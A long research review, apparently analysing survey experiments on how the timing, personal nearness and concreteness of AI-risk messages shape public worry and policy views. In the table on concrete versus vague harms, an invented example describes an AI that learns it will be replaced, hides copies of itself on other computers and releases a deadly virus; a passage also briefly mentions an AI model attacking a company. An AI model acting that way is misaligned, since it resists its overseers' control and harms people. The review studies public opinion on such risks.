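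How a survey treats people who answer "never" can matter just as much. If the Swedish researchers had reported a median that included everyone, it would have been "never" for AI doing all jobs. Without the people who said it would not happen, the median falls in the bracket of 11 to 15 years. Both are correct summaries of the same answers. Before comparing median dates from two surveys, a reader should check whether each survey allowed people to say "never" and whether the median counts them.

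The best way for experimenters to learn participants' prior beliefs about timing is to ask them, because age, gender and education predict those beliefs poorly. Among the Swedes who expected a given development, education and gender had almost no relation to when they expected it. Older people expected mass unemployment and uncontrollable superintelligence slightly sooner (correlations of −0.13 and −0.19).

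People who accept an early arrival date for powerful AI may still not expect it to eliminate many jobs. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports a survey from October 2025 to February 2026 in which economists expected AI to advance well beyond today's systems by 2030, but expected labor force participation, the share of adults working or looking for work, to stay close to its historical trend. If the public reasons the same way, a message can convince people that powerful AI is close without making them worry about their jobs.

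### How far ahead the question looks

The time limit in a survey question can change the answer as much as the definition does. The table shows the cumulative share of respondents to the Swedish survey who expected each development within a given number of years.

| Development | Within 5 years | Within 10 years | Within 20 years | Ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very large increase in unemployment | 9% | 28% | 39% | 41% |
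| AI doing all jobs as well as humans | 5% | 13% | 23% | 28% |
| Superintelligent machines beyond human control | 3% | 10% | 23% | 34% |

One in ten Swedes expects uncontrollable superintelligence within ten years, and one in three expects it at some point, so a newspaper could report either figure as the share who expect it. The choice matters less for unemployment, because most people who expect it at all expect it within ten years.

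The same arithmetic applies to extinction. The next 50 years include the next ten, so anyone who answers consistently must give the longer period at least as high a probability. A higher number for the longer period therefore doesn't show that people find distant dangers more frightening. They may even believe the danger will decline. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% in the next ten years and 20% in the next 50 thinks later decades are, on average, slightly safer than the first, since a steady 5% per decade would give about 23% over 50 years.

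In an experiment that varies dates, a question's time limit can also create a difference between groups that has nothing to do with how they feel about the danger. Suppose everyone is asked how likely they are to lose their job in the next ten years. People who believe the 2026 message should give higher answers than people who believe the 2060 message, even if the prospect horrifies both groups equally. A ten-year question thus favors the early dates. If Menon and Zhang used one, it is even more striking that the early dates did no better.

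A question about the respondent's whole lifetime would test the 2060 message more fairly, although it gives young people more years to worry about than old ones. Asking about both the next ten years and the next 40 is safer. If an early date raises worry about the next ten years but not about the next 40, respondents have only come to expect the same harm sooner. If it raises both, they have come to see the harm itself as more likely or more serious.

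### Dates for loss of control and extinction

Menon and Zhang gave dates only for job loss. Dates for loss of control or extinction might work differently, for several reasons.

About half of the Swedes who expected uncontrollable superintelligence thought it was more than 15 years away. Only about 13% of those who expected a very large rise in unemployment thought that was so far off. A message that dates mass unemployment to 2030 would therefore contain little news for many people who already expect it, while the same date for loss of control would be much earlier than many believers expect. But two-thirds of the Swedish respondents thought uncontrollable superintelligence would never come. To accept a message that it is four years away, they would have to change their minds about both whether it will come and how soon. An early date could therefore have a larger or smaller effect for loss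 of control than it had for job loss.

The reader's age should also matter less for extinction than for job loss, because retirement protects people only from job loss. Extinction in 2060 would kill everyone still alive then, and many older readers will think of their children and grandchildren. Changing an early date to a late one may therefore reduce worry about extinction less than it reduces worry about job loss.

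The policy questions would also have to cover safety tests, limits on the most powerful systems and international agreements instead of retraining and a basic income. Support for some of these measures is already so high that changing the stated date could not raise it much.

### Repeating the experiment after March 2024

Respondents in March 2024 judged forecasts about a technology that many of them had barely used. Since then, AI has become more important to voters in Blue Rose Research's polling, and an OpenAI model has attacked Hugging Face.

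This could change the results in either direction. If disbelief limited the effect of early dates, they should work better now that the forecasts seem less outlandish. But people who already expect powerful AI within a few years will learn nothing from reading an early date in a message.

Nobody can rerun the original experiment unchanged, because 2026, one of its stated arrival dates, is no longer in the future. To keep the same distances of two, six and 36 years, a researcher in 2026 would need to use 2028, 2032 and 2062. Reusing 2030 and 2060 would keep the wording the same, but 2030 is now four years away instead of six, so any change in the results could come from the shorter wait as well as from changes in public opinion.

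## Placing the harm in the respondent's own job, family or community

A warning about jobs can describe the economy ("millions of office jobs will go") or the reader's own future ("your job will go"), and a reader can believe the first without believing the second. Menon and Zhang varied only the date. To test personal nearness, a researcher would give two groups forecasts with the same date and probability, one about the reader's own occupation and the other about a different occupation.

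Researchers have mostly compared people who get information about job loss with people who get none, which can't isolate the effect of making the threat personal. But some of these experiments were about jobs in general and others were about the respondent's own job, so comparing their results gives a rough idea of whether making it personal matters.

### Warning that jobs in general will go

Battiston and colleagues wrote three statements for their fictitious politician, all about the economy as a whole. In the pessimistic one, the politician predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions, and promised policies to protect workers. In the optimistic one, he or she predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised policies to promote automation and AI. The balanced one combined the two. About 2,700 people read each statement, and 3,304 read none. The table shows the effect of each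 statement, in percentage points, compared with reading none.

| Statement | Wants politicians to intervene | Mentions job losses when giving reasons | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 | +0.8 (not significant) |

The pessimistic statement promised intervention as well as describing a threat, and some readers may have asked for intervention because a politician had just offered them a reasonable-sounding version of it. The 12-point rise in mentions of job losses is weaker evidence of worry than it seems, because respondents had to answer questions about the statement correctly before they could continue, which left job losses fresh in their minds when they wrote down their reasons. Some people, particularly younger and less educated ones, dropped out at those questions, but the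 results became slightly stronger when the researchers reweighted the sample to correct for this.

The statements did not change how likely respondents thought they were to lose their own jobs, which suggests that they were worried about the country and not about themselves. Older people's answers fit that explanation. Most people over 65 have no job to lose, yet among the 2,664 respondents in the oldest age group, the pessimistic statement raised willingness to sign a petition by 6.7 points, and support for the pessimistic petition in particular by 7.7 points. The researchers looked at many subgroups, so a few would show an effect by chance, but the 7.7-point estimate is about four times its standard error, which would be unusual even among many subgroups.

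In a follow-up about two months later, with 2,991 respondents, the groups no longer differed in their demand for intervention. The effect may have disappeared, but the follow-up was too small to be sure. If half of the pessimistic statement's original effect had remained, a survey of that size would have had less than a one-in-three chance of detecting it.

### Letting people use the technology

Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024), in *Rage Against the Machine?*, gave people direct experience of AI but no warning about it. In July 2023 they recruited 1,041 working-age adults in the UK who had ChatGPT accounts and set them three tasks: improving a rude and badly spelled email, judging the persuasiveness of two texts about universal basic income, and answering questions about a difficult passage from a law school admission test. The researchers encouraged a randomly chosen 504 to use ChatGPT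 and told the other 537 not to. They predicted that seeing ChatGPT do office work would make people more afraid for their jobs and more negative about AI.

| Statement | Share agreeing in the group without ChatGPT | Effect of using ChatGPT, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| AI, software or a robot is likely to replace me within five years | 19% | −2.7 (not significant) |
| I am likely to lose my job because I, or others, have different technological skills | 9% | +0.2 (not significant) |
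| People like me are likely to benefit from AI | 62% | +8.8 |
| The government should limit some forms of AI | 67% | −8.3 |
| AI poses a serious threat to humanity | 49% | −10.2 |

Both predictions failed. The 95% confidence interval for fear of replacement runs from −7.4 to 2.0 points, so using ChatGPT is unlikely to have raised that fear by more than about 2 points. Belief in a threat to humanity also fell, from 49% to 39%, which counts against any hope among campaigners that people will take catastrophic risk more seriously once they have used AI. Using a technology makes it feel familiar but doesn't necessarily make the harm feel close. These participants used ChatGPT to help with assigned tasks, and most found it useful. Watching a system do their whole job without them might have alarmed them more.

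People who used ChatGPT also became more supportive of government help for workers. Support for government-provided training rose by 0.21 points on a five-point scale, or about 0.2 SD. Support for a job guarantee and for unemployment benefits each rose by about 0.1 SD, but neither increase was significant at the 5% level. Participants also placed themselves a third of a point further left on an 11-point left-right scale.

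Haslberger and colleagues suggest that users felt safe themselves but concluded that other people would need help. They had not preregistered this explanation, and the content of the tasks may also explain the result. One task was about universal basic income, so participants in the ChatGPT group probably read the chatbot's assessment of the arguments for a larger welfare state just before they answered questions about the welfare state. Repeating the experiment with texts on an unrelated subject would show how much this mattered.

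### Telling workers the risk to their own occupation

Neither of those experiments told respondents anything about their own occupation. Golin and Rauh, Zhang, and a group led by Massimo Anelli have run experiments that did.

Golin and Rauh (2022), in *The Impact of Fear of Automation*, asked 4,284 American workers how likely they were to lose their job to automation, robots or AI within ten years. The average answer was 35%. Half of the respondents then saw a figure for their own occupation next to the answer they had just given. The figure was the average guess of people in that occupation in a 2020 survey. It was not a scientific forecast, but the researchers only needed it to change people's beliefs. A figure of 40% could be good or bad news, depending on whether the worker had guessed above or below it.

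The further the figure exceeded a worker's guess, the more it raised the income tax rate and the universal basic income the worker preferred. When the figure was 50 to 100 percentage points above the guess, the preferred tax rate rose by 4 points and the preferred basic income more than doubled. Workers who had guessed too low also became more inclined to join a union, but the information did not make people more likely to plan to retrain or change occupation. In Trippenbach and colleagues' focus groups, by contrast, people often thought it was up to them to retrain.

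The largest effects probably apply to few people. A gap of 50 points is only possible in an occupation with a figure of at least 50%. Even in food service and transport, where workers worried most, the average answer in Golin and Rauh's survey was just under 50%. Typical bad news was much milder and will have had a smaller effect.

The experiment also can't show that the news worked because it was personal. Nobody saw the same figure for someone else's occupation, and a worker who learned that 60% of truck drivers' jobs were at risk might also have wanted a higher basic income. The experiment randomized who saw a figure, but whether the figure was bad news depended on each worker's earlier guess. People who guess low may react differently to any warning than people who guess high.

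Golin and Rauh randomly varied how close the messenger was to the respondent. They told some workers that the figure came from expert economists at the University of Oxford, and others that it came from people "like you" in similar jobs. The second version had a slightly larger effect on support for redistribution.

Zhang's *No Rage Against the Machines*, which began as a 2019 working paper with three experiments, is older and found fewer effects. Haslberger and colleagues report that Zhang gave people some information about automation in general and some about their own jobs, and that both kinds changed their factual beliefs but neither changed their policy preferences. In a passage quoted in Berkman Klein Center's *no rage against machines* (2019), Zhang wrote that raising awareness of automation did not increase support for policies to prepare workers or reduce opposition to globalization.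 Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019) reported that in all three studies, people kept their views on immigration and trade even after seeing evidence that automation was the bigger threat to jobs.

Golin and Rauh call Zhang's evidence on policy preferences inconclusive, which is a weaker claim than "no effect". Their own results suggest one way a study could miss an effect. As with arrival dates, good news for some respondents can cancel out bad news for others unless the researcher first asks respondents for their own estimates. This matters more now that many workers already see the threat as personal. Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026) found in *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* that the average American worker saw a 20% chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years, so a leaflet that put the chance at 10%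 would reassure that worker.

### Which policies a personal threat affects

The choice of policies may also explain some of the disagreement. In *Technological Risk and Policy Preferences*, Gallego, Kuo and colleagues (2022) distinguished policies that compensate workers for technological change from policies that prevent it. Their Spanish respondents mostly viewed new technology at work positively. Those who were concerned about it wanted to slow it down, but the researchers found little evidence that they wanted more compensation.

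Battiston and colleagues summarize an unpublished 2025 experiment in which Anelli, Colantone, Gallego and Stanig showed workers videos of a language model performing the most frequent core task of their own occupation. The videos similarly changed support for regulating AI and taxing automation, but not for traditional redistribution. By contrast, Golin and Rauh found that a threat to people's own jobs raised support for redistribution. The studies differed in their questions, their countries and the kind of AI that people had heard of at the time, so it is hard to say which difference explains the conflicting results.

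Some workers may not want compensation because money is only part of what they would lose. Jacobs (2026), in *What is Work For?*, surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in the UK, the US, Denmark and India. Only 26% of workers valued their job mainly for its pay and benefits, while a third valued it mainly for a sense of purpose, learning or contribution. One in five said they would stay in their job even if offered a guaranteed income of 120% of their salary. A message about job loss could badly frighten these workers without raising their support for a basic income. Jacobs did not run an experiment, so his survey can't show that this happens, but it is a good reason for experiments on job loss to ask about policies that would slow automation or let workers keep their jobs, as well as about compensation.

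A researcher could use similar videos to test personal nearness directly by recruiting accountants and translators, then showing half of each group a model doing accounts and the other half a model translating. Each video would be personal for one group and not the other, so differences between the videos themselves would cancel out. Detecting an effect of 0.10 SD with 80% power would take about 1,570 people who saw their own work and 1,570 who saw the other occupation's.

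*Beliefs about Bots* (2025) used a partly similar design with employers. One group saw expert assessments of how far software could automate the work of tax clerks and tax assistants, and another saw assessments for tax advisors and auditors. The experiment measured plans for hiring, firing and wages, so it provides little evidence about public opinion, but it shows that it is practical to give people figures for different occupations.

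### Writing the danger into one's own life

The As-If Machine makes a harm more personal than any of the job experiments, although it deals with science funding and satellite cybersecurity, not AI risk. Ashkinaze and colleagues asked participants about their circumstances, and software used the answers to generate an opening event, predict its consequences for that person and turn them into a plot. Participants then continued the story, for about six minutes in the science study. Whenever they paused, the software suggested a few words, which they could accept or ignore. The science story began with a 14-month wait for a medical appointment, because cuts to training grants had left too few specialists. The other study followed the same procedure with a cyberattack on satellites that disrupted everyday life.

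Each study had two control groups. One read an expert-written story on the same topic, and the other used the same software to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. The table gives the difference, in standard deviations, between the people who wrote about their own lives and each control group.

| Outcome | Compared with | Science funding (1,007 people) | Satellite cybersecurity (894 people) |
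|---|---|---|---|
| How close the issue felt | Expert-written story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| How close the issue felt | Unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Policy attitudes | Expert-written story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Policy attitudes | Unrelated writing | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.67 |

The unrelated writing task controls for the effort and novelty of writing with an AI system, but not for thinking about the topic. Some of the 0.80 SD difference in closeness would therefore probably appear after any text about science funding.

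The expert-written story controls for the topic and for the chance that participants guess what the researchers hope to find. In the science study, though, the expert story was about a girl cured of cancer by a new therapy, so one group read about a success of science while the other wrote about a failure to fund it. The two texts therefore differed in more than whether the story was about the participant. The satellite study is better in this respect because both groups dealt with the consequences of a cyberattack, but one group still read while the other wrote. A third control group, which used the software to write about the same event in a stranger's life, would isolate the personal element.

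### Prior familiarity

Writing about their own lives affected people more when they knew little about the issue. In the science study, 488 participants rated their familiarity with science funding at 1 or 2 on a seven-point scale. Compared with the expert-written story, the personal one made the issue feel 0.55 SD closer to them and raised their support for funding by 0.32 SD. Among the 519 more familiar participants, the issue felt only 0.16 SD closer and support barely changed.

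The pattern was similar for satellites, but the difference between more and less familiar people was statistically significant only in the comparison with unrelated writing. The researchers did not assign familiarity at random, so a related trait, such as age or political interest, may explain part of the pattern.

If familiarity is what matters, a personal story about AI taking jobs might have less effect than one about satellites, because people have already heard a lot about AI and jobs. A personal story might have more effect when the danger is something like loss of control, which fewer people have thought through. Nobody has tested either prediction with the As-If Machine.

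### Why the mediation analysis is not proof

Ashkinaze and colleagues also asked whether the stories changed attitudes by making the issue feel closer. They used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a treatment's effect passes through an intermediate variable, in this case closeness. The estimate is the story's effect on closeness multiplied by the relationship between closeness and attitudes. In the science study, it was 0.17 SD compared with the expert-written story and 0.33 SD compared with unrelated writing.

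Random assignment supports only the first of the two numbers, because the researchers decided who wrote a personal story but not who felt close to the issue. Someone with a chronic illness may feel close to a story about delayed appointments and also support medical research, even if feeling close has no effect on opinions. People who give everything high ratings would create the same relationship. Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledge the problem and calculated how large such a hidden influence would have to be to account for the second number. In the science study, it would need to create a correlation of about 0.40 between the parts of closeness and attitudes that their model leaves unexplained. In the satellite study, the correlation would need to be at least 0.56.

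In the science results, the total effect on attitudes compared with unrelated writing was 0.10 SD, but the analysis attributed an effect of 0.33 SD to closeness. If both figures are right, the personal story must also have lowered support by 0.23 SD in some other way, perhaps because writing about their own predicament distracted people from funding as a public matter. A simpler possibility is that people who feel close to an issue tend to support it, but feeling close changes their opinions less than the analysis implies.

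The expert-written story provides a rough check on the mediation estimates. In the table, it made science funding feel about 0.44 SD closer than unrelated writing did (0.80 minus 0.36). In the mediation analysis, each additional SD of closeness went with 0.4 to 0.5 SD more support, so the expert story should have raised support by about 0.2 SD. Instead, support was about 0.06 SD lower than after unrelated writing. For satellites, the same calculation gives an expected rise of about 0.3 SD, but the actual rise was 0.13 SD. These differences are imprecise, and a story about a cure may have reassured people that science was doing fine. Still, the mismatch is another reason to be cautious about the mediation estimates.

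### Family

Messages about children are popular in campaign tests, but none of the experiments above compares a harm to the respondent's own family with the same harm to someone else's. Participants in the As-If Machine studies could choose whether to write about their relatives.

A clean test would include only parents, because a message about "your daughter" makes no sense to anyone else. Researchers could tell half the parents that AI may make it hard for their own children to find a first job, and tell the other half that it may do so for children of the same age whose parents work in a different field. The researchers would need to ask who has children before assigning groups, preferably among other background questions, so that respondents don't start thinking about their families just before they read about AI.

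### The reader's town, state or country

None of these experiments randomly varied where an AI harm would happen, so they cannot show whether people worry more about catastrophic AI when a message names their own town, state or country. The results for jobs and satellites do not answer this question because they concern harm to the respondent personally. A campaign or polling firm may have tested it without attracting much notice.

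Battiston and colleagues' pessimistic statement raised demand for intervention by 10.8 points in Italy, 6.3 points in the United States and 2.7 points in Germany, where the effect was not significant. The gap between Italy and Germany is 8.1 points, with a 95% interval of roughly 2 to 14. This comparison doesn't test the effect of placing the harm nearer to respondents, because people weren't randomly assigned to countries and the message did not place the harm nearer in one country than in another. The gap could come from differences in the labor market, trust in politicians or the translation.

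For place, as for jobs, the two versions should be equally specific, so it would be better to name a state in both. Comparing "hospitals in your state" with "hospitals somewhere in the country" is a poor test because an attack on one particular state is less likely than an attack somewhere in the country. Some states may also seem more likely targets than others. To deal with that, a researcher can pair respondents from different states and have both members of a pair read about the same state. A text about an AI-directed cyberattack on Ohio's hospitals would be local for the respondent from Ohio and distant for her partner from Oregon. If half of the pairs read about the first member's state and half about the second's, each state appears equally often as the near place and the distant one.

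Placing the harm near the reader only works for harms that happen in a particular place, such as a cyberattack, a power cut or a local outbreak of an engineered disease. Human extinction would happen everywhere, so a writer can describe what it would look like in the reader's town but can't make it any nearer.

There is some reason to expect local job losses to matter politically. Free Systems' *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, an essay on how voters might react to AI, draws on a theory by Ansolabehere, Meredith and Snowberg that people judge the national economy by what happens to their neighbors and people like themselves. If that is right, layoffs at a local insurance office could worry a nurse who feels safe in her own job. The message "jobs in your county will go" might then have an effect that "jobs will go" and "your job will go" do not. But the theory is about economic conditions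 that people see around them, and reading a sentence about one's county may have a much weaker effect.

### Data centers are a different hazard

AI has already become a local issue where companies want to build data centers, which house the computers that run AI systems. Free Systems notes that calls for moratoria on new data centers are growing louder, but finds some merit in the journalist Matthew Yglesias's argument that the opposition has more to do with NIMBYism ("not in my backyard") than with AI. Residents can object to a data center because of noise, water use, electricity prices or the loss of farmland, and they could object to a warehouse or factory for much the same reasons.

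Living near a data center does not put anyone at greater risk from loss of control over AI. A model running in Virginia could attack a hospital in Arizona as easily as one across the street. So if a message about a data center "in your area" raises opposition to the building, the result shows that people dislike having one nearby, not that they have become more worried about AI itself or that naming their area would make a warning about loss of control more effective.

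A researcher could separate objections to the building from objections to AI by randomly varying both a planned data center's distance and its purpose, either training advanced AI or storing bank records. If distance matters equally for both purposes, people are reacting to the building. If it matters more for AI, something about AI adds to the local objection, although that could as easily be resentment of AI companies as fear of their systems. The questions afterwards should cover safety rules for AI as well as planning permission, because a company that is refused permission in one county can train the same model somewhere else.

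## Comparing concrete present harms with warnings of extinction

A campaigner who has decided when the harm occurs and whom it affects still has to choose which harm to describe and how much detail to give. These are separate choices, though people often treat them as one because they think of present harms, such as biased hiring software, as concrete and of extinction as abstract. A writer can describe either harm vaguely or in detail, as these invented sentences show.

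| Harm | Vague version | Detailed version |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | AI can treat people unfairly. | A company's AI system reads 4,000 job applications and rejects most of the women, because it learned from the records of the men the company used to hire. |
| Extinction | AI could wipe out humanity. | An AI system learns that its owners plan to replace it, hides copies of itself on other companies' computers and releases a virus that kills everyone. |

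Comparing a message about bias with one about extinction tests which harm worries people more, while the effect of concreteness is tested by comparing vague and detailed versions of the same harm. If a campaign compares a detailed story about biased hiring with a vague warning of extinction and the hiring story works better, nobody can tell whether the harm or the detail made the difference.

### The headline experiments

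Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, compared different harms in three preregistered experiments with 10,800 people from the online panel Prolific: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Nobody took part in more than one experiment.

Three groups each read five news headlines with short lead texts. One group read about existential threats from AI, another about its immediate dangers to society and the third about its benefits. The control group saw no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines and lead texts in the style of the New York Times so that they would not differ in tone or political slant between groups. The harms described could still differ in severity, familiarity and closeness in time.

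Participants then rated how likely they thought it was that AI would cause, or be capable of causing, possible outcomes. This measure was called "capability". After the first experiment, Hoes and Gilardi realized that the question might mix up how likely an outcome was with how serious it would be, so they added separate questions about its likelihood within ten years and the significance of its impact if it happened.

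In the June experiment, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones and rated the immediate harms as more likely, but they rated the impact of the two as roughly equal. Hoes and Gilardi conclude that people are much more concerned about immediate harms, though none of the three questions measured concern. Biased software already exists, so even someone who dreads extinction should rate bias as more likely. The ten-year limit also lowers the rating of extinction among people who expect it later.

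The equal impact ratings are stranger, since it is hard to think of an outcome with a greater impact than extinction. People may have rated every serious harm near the top of the scale, or they may have been unable to take the existential outcomes seriously enough to imagine them.

Timing may also explain some of the difference between the harms. In a 2023 experiment by Choi, people saw greater risks in AI when the text placed its effects in the near future rather than the distant future. This seems to conflict with Menon and Zhang's finding that earlier dates generally did not increase worry about job loss, although seeing risks in AI is different from worrying about job loss.

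The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, a news article about Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, says that respondents distinguished abstract scenarios from "specific tangible problems" and took the latter particularly seriously. This confuses a comparison between different harms with a comparison between abstract and concrete descriptions. Hoes and Gilardi did not test vague and detailed descriptions of the same harm, so their results can't show that people respond to tangibility. Nor can the low ranking of extinction messages when Trippenbach and colleagues asked people to choose among messages.

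### Effects of the extinction headlines

The table shows how the extinction headlines changed people's ratings. The corrected p-values adjust for the many hypotheses Hoes and Gilardi preregistered (69 across the three experiments).

| Rating | Experiment and scale | Effect in points | p-value | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harms | February, 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 | below 0.01 |
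| | June, 1–5 | +0.25 | below 0.01 | 0.01 |
| | June, 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | February, 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 | below 0.01 |
| | June, 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| | June, 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | May, 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| | June, 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harms | May, 1–10 | −0.42 | below 0.01 | 0.051 |
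| | June, 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

The extinction headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. Six of the seven estimates of the headlines' effect on ratings of immediate harms are also positive, the exception being the impact rating in May. Those ratings should have fallen if the headlines had distracted people from immediate harms.

The estimated fall in May deserves more attention than its corrected p-value suggests, because it is clearly significant without the correction. Correcting for many tests reduces false positives by making it harder to call any effect significant, but this also makes it easier for researchers to conclude that an effect is absent when that is what they want to show.

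The June experiment did not repeat the result, and the two estimates differ by more than chance would usually produce. The May participants each rated one immediate harm instead of all of them, and half were British, so either difference could have contributed to the gap. A simple average of the two estimates is a fall of about 0.16 points on the ten-point scale, with a 95% interval from roughly −0.36 to 0.05.

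The June experiment is the best evidence against the idea that warnings of extinction distract people from present harms. The 95% intervals calculated from its p-values rule out falls of more than about 0.2 points in the three ten-point ratings of immediate harms. Reading five headlines about extinction therefore reduced people's concern about present harms little, if at all, at least during the few minutes of the survey.

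### The dispute over distraction

Some critics argue that warnings of extinction distract from AI's present harms. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), an essay by a former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, quotes a *Nature* editorial that called for an end to talk of an AI doomsday while AI poses risks today. Other critics add that such talk serves the interests of technology companies. A humanities scholar interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* granted that thought experiments about superintelligence make wonderful stories, but said that superintelligence being easy to talk about does not make it the greatest risk.

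The essay replies that people can care about both kinds of risk and about the connections between them. Its title sums up the risk-management principle that the larger a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be to deserve attention. That argument concerns what people should do, and Hoes and Gilardi add evidence that people can take in a warning about extinction without dismissing present harms.

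Their evidence has persuaded few people to change sides in public. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist, has said that he was wrong about distraction, but that he changed his mind before the paper came out. He separates distraction in individual opinion from distraction in the coalitions that influence policy, and doubts that either has happened. He argues that since President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, safety and ethics campaigners have often benefited from each other's work, even though they are reluctant to cooperate.

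Others think warnings of extinction do their damage in government. Bareis and Ackerl argue that the catastrophe narrative is already shaping policy decisions and committing politicians to them. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the UK House of Lords warned that exaggerated fears for human existence must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems. A survey of the public can't show whether this is happening, because a minister may spend less time on biased software even if voters care about it as much as before.

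The experiments also asked for ratings, which let participants give both bias and extinction a 9, whereas editors and legislatures have to choose between issues because front-page space and legislative time are limited. Researchers could ask participants to divide 100 hours of parliamentary time, or a fixed research budget, among several AI problems. Hoes and Gilardi did have people rank outcomes, and also measured support for AI policies and willingness to sign a petition, but the main text of their article gives estimates only for capability, likelihood and impact.

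The choice of control group matters too. A newspaper that prints a story about extinction usually prints it instead of another story, which would sometimes have been about bias. If headlines about bias raise concern about bias, readers who get extinction headlines instead miss that increase, even though the extinction headlines themselves don't lower their concern. To measure that loss, a researcher should compare the extinction group with the group that read about immediate harms. Hoes and Gilardi have published their data, so anyone can make this comparison.

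The result also may not hold in reverse. Stories about bias might make extinction seem less serious, for example by suggesting that AI's problems are ordinary ones that regulators can fix.

### A long article against a one-sentence warning

An experiment published in *Science Communication* in 2025 used much longer texts. In May 2024, the researchers gave some Americans a 426-word mock news article on the benefits of AI and others a 405-word one on its risks. Both articles covered the same topics. On education, for example, the first promised personalized learning, while the second warned that students might never learn to write and would spend more time with devices than with teachers. Everyone read a short definition of AI, and a control group read nothing else. The table gives the effects relative to the control group on seven-point scales.

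| Outcome | Benefits article | Risks article |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have positive effects on jobs, health care, safety, education and quality of life | +0.40 | −0.80 |
| AI's benefits outweigh its risks | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| Support for developing AI | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| Importance of federal regulation | Not significant | +0.21 |
| Trust in science to solve problems | Not significant | −0.22 |
| Scientists should understand all the problems before releasing more AI | Not significant | +0.31 |

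The article's text gives identical coefficients for the second and third rows, possibly because of a copying error. If the third row is right, its p-values imply an SD of about 1.8 points, so the risks article lowered support for developing AI by nearly 0.4 SD. It raised support for regulation by only about 0.12 SD, which suggests that people can become less supportive of a technology without wanting the government to do much more about it.

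The researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but had no such rule for the control group. This left 829 readers of the benefits article, 877 readers of the risks article and 1,330 controls. If the groups started out equal in size, more than a third of the people assigned an article are missing. People who skim articles about AI may also care less about it, and the control group still includes such people. The comparison between the two articles is more reliable because the rule applied to both. It shows a gap of 1.2 points on AI's effects on daily life.

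The researchers contrast their results with those of an earlier experiment, *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, which used one-sentence messages. The negative message was that AI brings many dangers, will disrupt lives and could end humanity. Of those who read it, 55% supported developing AI, compared with 58% of those who read no message and 59% of those who read a positive one. The researchers suggest that these messages were too short and lacked the detail to change opinions much.

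That is plausible, but the two experiments also took place years apart, measured support differently and warned of different things. The long article made several arguments at once, and the researchers who tested it acknowledge that they can't say which ones worked. In the earlier experiment, some participants saw images of menacing AIs from films alongside the text. The images had no effect on their opinions, perhaps because people discounted them as fiction. This is one reason to doubt that anything easier to picture will be more persuasive.

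Mitts and Raviv (2024), in *How Media Coverage and Elite Communication Shape Public Opinion on AI Regulation*, tested messages about racial bias, automation and language models, and varied the source as well as the content. The design is useful for learning which present harms raise support for regulation, but all three themes are present harms, so the study doesn't compare them with extinction.

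### One victim or many

The closest thing to a test of concreteness is an honors thesis by Tabi Ward, which the blog post *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* summarizes. Ward and her collaborators wrote short stories about biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots and AI used to design chemical weapons. Each story had two versions, one about an individual victim and one that gave statistics on the size of the problem. Each of 1,794 people in the US, the UK and Australia read one story and rated their concern about AI risks before and after.

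All the stories raised concern, but those about a single victim raised it by 0.06 points more on the concern measure (p = 0.016). If equal numbers of people read each version, that p-value implies an effect of at most about 0.11 SD, and probably less, because adjusting for people's earlier answers makes smaller differences detectable. So a victim's story probably works a little better than statistics, but not by enough to make a large difference to a campaign.

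Ward's design keeps the type of harm the same, unlike Hoes and Gilardi's, but it still changes more than the amount of detail. A statistic is also specific, and it tells readers that many people are affected, which ought to increase their concern. A story about one victim lacks that advantage, so the effect of describing a person in detail could be larger than the thesis found. Readers rated the victim stories as more vivid, and a mediation analysis attributed the extra concern to vividness. But the experiment did not assign vividness at random, so the analysis has the same weakness as the one for the As-If Machine.

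The As-If Machine provides little evidence on whether concrete detail matters, because both groups got a detailed scenario. Ashkinaze and colleagues analyzed 23,496 occasions on which the software suggested text and found that it mostly supplied concrete detail, while participants supplied emotion and a first-person view. The expert-written story about satellites also described everyday consequences. Any extra immersion in the personal stories, compared with the expert-written ones, could be explained by people feeling closer to the issue. If anything, this suggests that relevance to the participant mattered more than a richer story.

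In a casual survey for the research group AI Impacts, Nathan Young and a colleague came closer to holding the catastrophe fixed. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* reports how various arguments for AI risk changed Americans' estimates of the chance of disaster. The appeal to expert opinion did worst, and arguments about black boxes and control also did poorly. On average, people found every argument similarly compelling, including a control argument. The survey varied the reason for expecting a catastrophe, not how fully the text described it, so an argument could have done poorly because of its logic, its wording or its lack of examples.

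Meijuan Zhang's (2026) dataset from China, *Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, may help a little. It describes an experiment with 635 adults that varied whether an AI risk was visible or invisible and which of six sources described it. Comparing all the visible risks with all the invisible ones could reliably detect effects no smaller than about 0.22 SD, which is twice the largest effect consistent with Ward's result. An invisible risk can also be concrete, such as an altered dose in a hospital record.

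### Why detail can make a danger seem likelier

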